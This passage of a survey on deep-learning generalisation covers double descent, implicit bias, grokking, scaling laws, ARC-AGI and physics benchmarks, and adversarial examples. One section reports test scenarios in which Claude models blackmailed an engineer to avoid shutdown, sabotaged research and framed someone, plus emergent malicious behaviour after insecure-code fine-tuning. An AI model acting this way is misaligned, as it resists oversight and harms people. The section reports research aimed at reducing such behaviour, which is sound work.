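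The second descent also doesn't always reach a better result than the first. In the table, the model with one weight is still the closest. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, found that the second descent never reaches a better result when every input direction has equal variance and the model includes all the relevant inputs. Larger models do better when a small model would miss relevant inputs, or when many inputs are noisy readings of a few underlying causes. Photographs seem closer to the second case, since their thousands of pixels depend on a few objects.

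The best evidence for deep networks comes from Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, whose *Deep Double Descent* (2019) found the curve both as networks grew and as a single network trained for longer. In one set of experiments, described in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), they gave 15% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and trained for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Near the threshold, more data can make a network worse, because it raises the threshold to the network's size. Their conference abstract mentions cases where even four times as much data did not help.

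These conditions are unusual, though. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* specifies training without early stopping or regularisation, and *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the effect is most prominent with added label noise. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020), Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved that a well-tuned penalty on large weights removes the peak in some linear models, and found that it reduces the peak in neural networks. Belkin and colleagues also note that a network needs roughly one parameter per training example per class to reach the threshold. For ImageNet that is about a billion parameters, more than many successful ImageNet networks had. Double descent therefore shows that a huge model need not overfit, but it can't explain why those networks generalised.

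Overfitting in deep networks is also not always benign. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign overfitting from tempered overfitting, where the model is roughly right everywhere but fitting the noise clearly reduces its accuracy. The networks in the previous section that were trained on CIFAR-10 with partly randomised labels seem to show tempered overfitting, since their test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels.

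### The implicit bias of gradient descent

In the regression example, the learner had an explicit preference for small weights. Gradient descent finds the same solution without one, provided all the weights start at zero. Each step adds multiples of training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always a combination of training inputs, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit with that form. Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias because it comes from the training algorithm and does not appear in the loss.

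A similar result holds for classification. If one flat boundary can separate two classes perfectly, usually infinitely many can. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on the usual losses tends towards the boundary with the maximum margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example.

To see why, write the weights as a length $c$ times a direction $u$, and let $m_i$ be the distance of example $i$ from the boundary. With an exponential loss, the total is

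$$\sum_i e^{-c\,m_i}.$$

Once every example is on the correct side, increasing $c$ always lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever. As they grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. At $c = 10$, an example at distance 1 contributes $e^{-10}$ and one at distance 2 contributes $e^{-20}$, about 22,000 times less. The gradient then depends almost entirely on the nearest examples, so gradient descent turns the boundary away from them, which widens the margin.

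The turning is very slow. Soudry and colleagues showed that it is only logarithmic in the progress of the loss, so halving the remaining error in direction can take roughly the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand. This is a reason to keep training after the training error reaches zero. An extension of the theorem covers deep networks whose output scales by a fixed power when all the weights scale together. According to *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Lyu and Li found in 2020 that margins kept growing on MNIST and CIFAR after the networks had fitted all their training data, as the extension predicts.

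But the theorem also applies to random labels. If a network can separate them, gradient descent will move towards the maximum-margin solution, which will still be useless on new images. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to draw on the data as well as on which solution the algorithm picks.

There is also evidence that the algorithm matters less than this work suggests. Practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step, and many researchers credited this randomness with finding good solutions. Wilson cites a 2021 experiment by Geiping and colleagues in which large image networks did nearly as well when every step used the whole training set. Chiang and colleagues (2022) used no gradients and instead drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalised competitively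 with trained ones.

### Flat minima

The training loss can be pictured as a landscape over all possible weights. Some low points lie in wide basins, where the weights can change a good deal before the loss rises, and others lie in narrow ravines. The flat-minima explanation is that networks in wide basins generalise better and that training tends to find these basins. This fits well with the bounds of the previous section. In a wide basin, the weights need fewer digits of precision, so the network has a shorter description. The network also tolerates the random noise that Dziugaite and Roy added to get their guarantee.

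Training does have a mechanism that avoids ravines. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, that factor is below −1, and the weights jump back and forth across the ravine, farther each time, until they leave it. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is a curvature of 20. Larger steps lower the limit and so force a network into flatter regions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces experiments on CIFAR-10 with three architectures, in which the sharpest curvature climbed to about $2/\eta$ during training and then stayed near that value.

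However, flatness depends on how one writes the network down, as Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017. For example, suppose a tiny network $f(x) = a\max(0, bx)$, with $b$ and $x$ positive, has the squared loss $\tfrac12(abx - y)^2$. The curvature of the loss with respect to $a$ is $b^2x^2$. Multiplying $b$ by 10 and dividing $a$ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, because $ab$ stays the same, but makes this curvature 100 times larger. The same kind of rescaling turns a flat minimum of a large network into a sharp one that generalises identically.

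Wilson accepts this and still thinks the link is real, since flat solutions tend to be more compressible and to have wider margins. Ordinary training would not find the artificially sharpened networks, so flatness may well be a useful sign of good generalisation among networks trained in the same way. But it cannot be the cause of good generalisation if someone can change it a hundredfold without changing any prediction. Simon and colleagues' list of open questions includes why lower curvature sometimes improves generalisation.

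### Simplicity and the volume of parameter space

The guess-and-check result suggests an explanation of generalisation that doesn't depend on a particular algorithm. If most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise, almost any search will find a good one. Under this explanation, simple functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones do.

A network with two weights already shows a slight preference of this kind. Let $f(x) = abx$, and draw $a$ and $b$ uniformly between −1 and 1. The slope $ab$ has a 5.6% chance of falling within 0.01 of zero, but only a 0.7% chance of falling within 0.01 of ½. The slope is near zero whenever either weight is near zero, whatever the value of the other, whereas a slope near ½ requires $b$ to be close to $1/(2a)$. In general, when a function doesn't depend on part of the network, the weights in that part can vary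 freely, so the function takes up more volume in the space of possible weights.

Wilson argues that flat, compressible solutions occupy a greater share of parameter space in larger networks, which may explain why adding parameters can help. He cites measurements in which larger trained networks had fewer directions of high curvature than smaller ones, and in which larger language models had a stronger bias towards simple sequences. The bound that Zhang and Louis found most successful is based on the chance that a random network fits the training data, which measures the same volume.

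Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, makes this idea rigorous. In classical statistics, the best weights form a single point, and the volume of nearly-as-good weights shrinks at a rate set by the number of parameters. In the two-weight example with a target slope of zero, the best weights form two crossing lines, $a = 0$ and $b = 0$, and the classical formulas fail where they cross. Watanabe's theory replaces the parameter count with a number that describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. This number can be far smaller than the parameter count. A research programme called developmental interpretability uses the theory to study training as a series of sudden transitions between regions with different geometry.

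The theory describes an average over all good weight settings, weighted by how well they fit, whereas real training follows one path from one starting point. Guess-and-check is far too slow to test whether the two agree for a full-sized network. There is also no agreed measure of simplicity. Simon and colleagues write that researchers have characterised the bias precisely only in highly specific settings. A preference for simple functions helps only if real-world problems are simple, so this account, like the maximum-margin theorem, is incomplete without a description of natural data.

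### Infinitely wide networks

Neural networks are hard to analyse because the output depends on the weights in a complicated way. If the weights barely move during training, a straight-line approximation around their starting values $\theta_0$ is enough:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The network is then a linear regression with one input per parameter, and the two-point example applies to it directly. Under a common way of scaling the weights, this approximation becomes exact as the layers' width goes to infinity. Each weight changes by a negligible amount, but there are so many that together they change the output a lot.

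The central quantity is the neural tangent kernel. Let $g_j(x)$ be the slope of the output on $x$ with respect to weight $j$ at the start of training. The kernel multiplies the slopes for two inputs, weight by weight, and adds up the products:

$$K(x, x') = \sum_j g_j(x)\,g_j(x').$$

The kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the prediction for input $x$. If the network's output on $x'$ is too high by $e$, a step of size $\eta$ on the squared loss changes the output on $x$ by $-\eta K(x,x')e$. Because the kernel stays fixed, adding up these changes gives a formula for the final network. Theorists can then calculate the expected test error from the architecture and the statistics of the data before any training. For linearised networks these calculations match experiments closely, and none of the other explanations so far predicts test error this well.

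Real networks depart from this picture because their neurons change during training. A trained image network develops neurons that respond to useful patterns, which researchers call feature learning, whereas neurons in the fixed-kernel limit keep their random starting responses. Simon and colleagues reproduce a demonstration in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the network's output was scaled down, its neurons grew and lined up with the three target directions, but when the output was scaled up, they hardly moved, even though the loss still fell. Networks in this second, "lazy" regime need more data, so the theory tends to overestimate how much a real network requires. For some tasks, theorists have proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than any fixed kernel.

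A different scaling of the last layer gives an infinitely wide network that does learn features. With this scaling, engineers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. There is no accompanying general formula for test error, because the kernel now changes as the network learns.

### Grokking

In the cases above, a network's test accuracy improves roughly alongside its training accuracy. In 2022 Power and colleagues reported an exception, which they named grokking. Small networks learning arithmetic fitted all their training examples early on, but did badly on new ones for a long time before improving sharply. In a typical version, the network is trained on a quarter of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96, and tested on the rest. In Litman and Guo's *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), the network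 took 29,450 steps of a standard algorithm to reach 95% accuracy on the unseen problems.

Linear regression can again supply a mechanism. Suppose the weights start at large random values instead of zero. Gradient descent soon fits the training data, but it doesn't correct any part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training examples. That part does affect new examples, and it spoils the predictions for them. Only weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes it. If each step shrinks the weights by one part in 10,000, reducing the leftover part to 1% takes about 46,000 steps, long after the fit is complete. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that this kind of regression passes through all three stages, and gave bounds on the delay. They could lengthen or remove the delay by changing the training settings, and their formulas also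 described grokking in some non-linear networks.

Grokking may not matter much for large models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, report that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Researchers had to inflate the starting weights to produce it on data other than arithmetic, and on arithmetic it fades as the training set grows. Jeffares and van der Schaar make a similar complaint about double descent, which generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size. Grokking is still a useful counterexample because it shows that a network may not have finished learning even after it reaches perfect training accuracy and its test accuracy has stayed flat for a long time.

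### Scaling laws

The most accurate predictions in the field come from curve fitting. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, plot the test loss, and fit a formula such as

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is the loss that no model of this type can remove. Similar scaling laws hold for the amount of data and computation. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, halving the removable part of the loss would take $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as many parameters. Companies use such fits to decide how large a model to train before paying for it.

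Nobody knows why the curve has this shape or what sets the exponent. Proposed explanations include the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, and a power law in how often different skills are needed. Simon and colleagues judge that no framework can reliably predict exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings, although some recent work has made progress towards this. For now, researchers have to measure the exponent by training smaller models.

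The forecast also covers only average loss on data like the training data. If a larger model acquires an ability that matters for one token in 10,000, and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 nats to 0.5, the average falls by 0.00045 nats, too little to notice on the curve. A perfectly accurate scaling law could therefore miss the new ability, or a rare but serious failure.

### Attempts at a unified theory

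Simon and 13 colleagues argue that these fragments are turning into a science they call learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. They point to results that theorists can now derive and check. For networks with several layers but no non-linear steps, theorists can calculate the order in which training picks up the parts of a task, strongest first. They can also derive the test error of linearised networks, the $2/\eta$ limit on curvature, and the rule for carrying learning rates from small models to large ones. But the solvable models are mostly linear in either the data or the weights, and the group says that no unified framework has emerged for networks that are non-linear in both.

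Litman and Guo have proposed a more ambitious theory, which they apply to double descent, benign overfitting, implicit bias and grokking together. They keep the tangent kernel but let it change during training, so the theory includes feature learning. They treat the network's outputs on all its training examples as one long list of numbers. Training moves this list in some directions, which they call the signal channel, but not in others, which they call the reservoir. The same weight changes drive the outputs on test inputs, so error left in the reservoir cannot affect any test prediction. Inside the signal channel, a pattern that many examples share pushes the weights the same way at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. Random variation between batches partly cancels out, so its effect grows only with the square root of training time.

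For the squared loss, they proved that changes in the training outputs exactly determine changes in the test outputs. They checked this on a network whose kernel shifted by up to 4.8 times its original size. The predicted test changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of about 17%.

The theory also led to a new training rule, which updates a parameter only if the examples in a batch push it consistently enough in one direction. For a batch of $b$ examples whose slopes have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the condition is $\mu^2 > \sigma^2/(b-1)$. On the division problems, this cut the 29,450 steps to 5,950. When Litman and Guo fine-tuned a small language model on human preferences, 30% of which they had deliberately reversed, the rule raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%. Success on such different tasks is better evidence for the theory than another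 explanation of a known curve would be.

Litman and Guo's account of benign overfitting is less convincing. They attribute it to noise in the reservoir, but the reservoir holds error that training has not removed. Under the squared loss, a network that fits every noisy label exactly has no such error left, so its fitted noise must be harmless for some other reason, such as the cancellation among weak inputs in the regression example.

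A larger limitation is that the quantities in the theory come from the training run. The formula linking training outputs to test outputs holds for any test set, even one from a different source. But using it requires the network's gradients on the test inputs throughout training, and anyone who has those can run the finished network on the inputs instead. The training rule assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

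### What a good theory would predict

A theory of generalisation should be able to predict, from the training data, architecture and training procedure, how well a network will perform on a new kind of input. The tangent kernel allows predictions in advance, but only for networks that do not learn features. Scaling laws work for the networks people use, but they require a series of trained models and don't predict performance on unfamiliar data. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including the scaling exponents, that they expect learning mechanics to solve within a decade, but none directly concerns performance on a new kind of input. Simon and colleagues also favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, so even a successful theory would not cover adversarial examples.

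Recht and colleagues' rebuilt ImageNet test set could have provided a modest test for theories of generalisation. To pass, a theory would have had to use the two sets of photographs and the training recipe to predict that the best model's accuracy would fall by 11 points, before anyone ran the model on the new images.

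## How well do current models generalise beyond their training data?

Recht and colleagues could test image classifiers on new photographs because they knew which photographs the classifiers had trained on. Outside researchers rarely know this about a current language model, because its training data cover much of the public internet and its developer usually keeps the details private. A question that looks new may therefore have been in the training data, along with its answer.

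### Why clean tests are hard to build

Nobody set aside part of the internet as a test set before models began training on it. Test questions get into training data, a problem known as contamination, when people post them online, quote them in papers or send them to a company's model for scoring.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and 30 of them were in the training data with their answers. A model that has memorised those 30 and can solve 60% of the other 70 scores 72. A model that was trained on none of the questions and can solve 72% of them gets the same score, although the second model is better at solving new questions.

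Secret questions prevent this kind of leak, but they may still closely resemble public ones. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests they run. Their software sends a model grids of plain numbers and mentions neither the test nor any colours. Yet the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the test uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material, but they could not tell how much this material helped or whether it was included deliberately.

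If the secret puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, the test is in-distribution, and a high score shows only the kind of generalisation that an ordinary test set measures.

### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples, typically three, of an input grid and its output grid. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children have by about the age of four, such as objects and small numbers. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format with more complex rules. Each of its puzzles was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

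In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on its ARC-AGI-2 test scored 37.6%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers to test these models, so the puzzles could leak. Leaks are less likely in its annual contest, where entries run offline on puzzles that it keeps fully private. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the contest's winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. However, the models used in those entries may have been trained on the public puzzles.

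Changing a test's format is a harder test of generalisation than adding new puzzles in the same format. ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, replacing the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. The model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It must experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the test's technical paper, reports that people can solve every game. The best models scored under 1% at launch.

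A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency as well as success. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that the score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people took when they first saw it. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

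The scores below come from ARC Prize's results page, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal. In the "notes only" column, a model carries forward only the notes it writes between moves. In the last column, the developer's own software also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, notes only | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept |
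|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 was good at the puzzles and very bad at the games, although both use the same simple concepts. Part of its poor performance on the games was a failure of memory rather than of generalisation. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 did three times as well when it kept its reasoning between moves and its software condensed long sessions. With both changes, it solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

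Zeng and colleagues raised the score of Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, on the public games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing its weights. Their software makes the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot generalise. But people designed this procedure and could study the public games as they did so, which means some of the generalisation may be theirs rather than the model's.

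People keep their memories between moves, so the last column is the fairer comparison with human players. It shows that the best models can now learn unfamiliar games of this type. However, their developers had more than five months after the launch to train them on similar games, and we can't tell from the scores how much that helped. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its next test, due in early 2027, will require new ideas.

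Other models still score far higher on puzzles than on games. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6% in November.

### Unpublished physics problems

ARC-AGI avoids contamination by requiring almost no knowledge. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses problems that require a great deal of knowledge but have no published answers. It contains 50 research problems collected from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. The answers are numbers or sequences that are hard to guess.

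Many of the contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it. One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, in a four-dimensional space-time, and a published paper covers a similar case in five dimensions. The solver has to find or remember the paper's method, adapt the equations, and write a program to solve them. This is a modest distribution shift because the solver can reach the new answer with a known technique.

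Chandra and colleagues tested five AI agents that could write and run code. With web search, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, solved 27 and 21. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions. The one problem that every agent failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and its solution does not strictly follow the question's wording.

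Without web search, Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems. Each agent ran only once under each condition, so a difference of three problems may be due to chance. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas that the agents did not receive, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

Memory alone was not enough to solve the Page time problem. Gemini and GLM found the five-dimensional formulas but used them without the necessary changes, while Astra and Opus adapted them correctly. The strongest models can therefore extend known methods to new cases in many specialised fields, but the weaker ones sometimes just repeat the nearest case.

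Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out a leak. They also warn against treating the score as a measure of research ability, because a physicist has to choose a question and turn it into a calculation before solving it. In their experience, which they did not back with measurements, current agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting, and the new problems the agents propose are too concerned with dull details.

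### Training that transfers and training that does not

Developers also need a model's behaviour to generalise. A model that has learned to behave well in conversation should still do so when it works alone with software tools. In tests using fictional scenarios, however, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in the new setting the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, including fiction about badly behaved AIs.

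Researchers tried to make Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave less by giving it different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
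| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. But it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that was modelled on the test, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

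In the last step of preparing the advice data, a model rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude more closely. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so using different data does not by itself explain the success. Kutasov and colleagues think it helps to teach the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour, but they do not claim to fully understand why their methods work.

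Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere in unintended ways. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as insecure, so the effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the writer's intentions.

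Earlier training also affects how a model generalises from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different intended values for each, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values because the earlier documents had given them different inductive biases.

Reports from 2026 give mixed evidence on how often alignment training generalises well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that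 alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could already measure well. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a set of training examples how far their effect will spread.

### How much experience do models need?

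People seem to learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. Whether this is true of current models depends on which examples one counts.

ARC-AGI-3 measures experience within a game by counting the player's actions. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

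Some of this learning requires no change to the weights. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a contest entry around an openly available model. As it plays, the entry records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

The comparison looks very different if it includes everything learned before the game. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 146 million words in 20 years. A training set of a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, contains several thousand times as much text. Ilya Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people is partly about this difference. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a person also learns from sight and touch and starts with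 a brain shaped by evolution, while a language model learns about many more subjects than any person does.

Some puzzles can be solved without a large training set. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It is trained to find the shortest description of the example grids, so its loss directly favours simplicity. It solved 20% of one ARC-AGI-1 test set but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, though the best entries scored far higher.

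### What explains the pattern?

Some evidence fits the sceptical view that models interpolate, meaning that they handle a new task by blending similar ones from an enormous training set. This evidence includes the colour codes in Gemini's reasoning, the misapplied five-dimensional formulas, and GPT-5.6's poor score when puzzles became games. The later ARC-AGI-3 scores and AI proofs of long-standing mathematical conjectures fit this view less well. A broader definition of "interpolation" could cover any new combination of known methods, but it would no longer predict any particular failures.

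A developer could test the narrower claim by retraining a model with all puzzle games removed from its training data and everything else unchanged, then running both versions on ARC-AGI-3. If models only interpolate, the version trained without puzzle games should do much worse.

Models may instead learn general procedures, such as forming a guess and testing it, but need far more data than people to learn them. This would explain how GPT-6 Astra can learn a game in fewer moves than a person after training on more text than anyone could read. Removing the puzzle games should then make little difference, because the model could have learned how to experiment from other material. To measure how much more data models need, researchers could teach people and models the same invented skill and count the examples each needed. They would have to test models both by putting the examples in the input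 and by updating the weights on them, since the results could differ greatly.

Chollet and colleagues offered another explanation in January 2026, arguing that AI can reliably automate a task if the training data cover the subject well and the task provides feedback that a computer can check. Both the ARC puzzles and the physics problems have checkable answers. A model can test a proposed rule on the example grids before it answers, so some of its success comes from checking and revising its guesses. Software that made Gemini 3 Pro do this raised its ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, at almost 40 times the cost. Choosing a good research question provides no such feedback, and physicists found agents weak at it. The ethical advice data are a partial counterexample, because the training transferred even though ethical dilemmas have no checkable answers.

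It is hard to tell whether checkable answers help models generalise or just give them more practice, because developers can automatically produce and grade huge numbers of mathematics problems but cannot do the same for research judgement. To find out, a developer would have to give a model as much human-graded practice on open-ended work as it gets on mathematics. If the performance gap between the two then closed, the amount of practice would explain it.

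An easier way to measure how much models depend on checking during a task would be to give them each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle with one example pair instead of three, so that they could not test their rule on a second pair. Some puzzles would become ambiguous, so people would have to take the same version. Researchers could then measure how much further the models' scores fell than people's.

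## Why do adversarial examples exist?

The task changes that models struggled with in the previous section were obvious, but the changes in adversarial examples are hardly visible to people. Researchers still disagree about why these changes fool neural networks, and *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists at least six explanations in current use. Any explanation has to cover why a computed change fools a network when random noise of the same size does not, and why the same change often fools other networks too.

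### Linearity: small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Researchers had earlier speculated that the cause was the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

A linear model with weights $w_i$ gives an input $x$ the score $\sum_i w_i x_i$. If an attacker changes each input by $\eta_i$, the score changes by $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The best attack raises every input with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every input with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by

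$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and an attacker can change each input by up to 8/255, each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but together they shift it by about 0.96 if their signs match those of the weights. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.017. The aligned change is 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 inputs, it would be 388 times as effective.

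To apply this to a network, the attacker replaces the loss near the image with a straight-line approximation:

$$L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)^\top \eta.$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the best change within the budget is

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient calculation, whereas projected gradient descent repeats a smaller version of the same step.

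The attack worked well, whereas it would usually have failed if networks were strongly non-linear, because the approximation would have broken down over the length of the step. On MNIST, with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When the three researchers varied the size of the change along the attack direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, so an attacker does not have to find a precise point.

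Broad regions also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same task learn roughly the same weights, changing an input in a direction that fools one will fool the others. When the deeper network and a simple linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored example, agreed with the deeper network in only 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

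Later evidence complicates the linear explanation. Most modern networks are piecewise linear, which means that they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered copy lie in different regions, and that a path in the attack direction crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. The paper presents this as falsifying the linear explanation. This rules out exact linearity, but neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, so a network's response could be almost linear even along a path that crosses many boundaries. Stronger evidence against the explanation is that repeated small steps fool networks more often than one large step, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If the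 loss were truly linear, the extra steps would gain nothing.

The link with the number of inputs has held up better. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several lower resolutions, changing the number of inputs but keeping the content. Across a range of architectures, attacks needed less distortion as the resolution rose. Both the linear explanation and theories based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces predict this result, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

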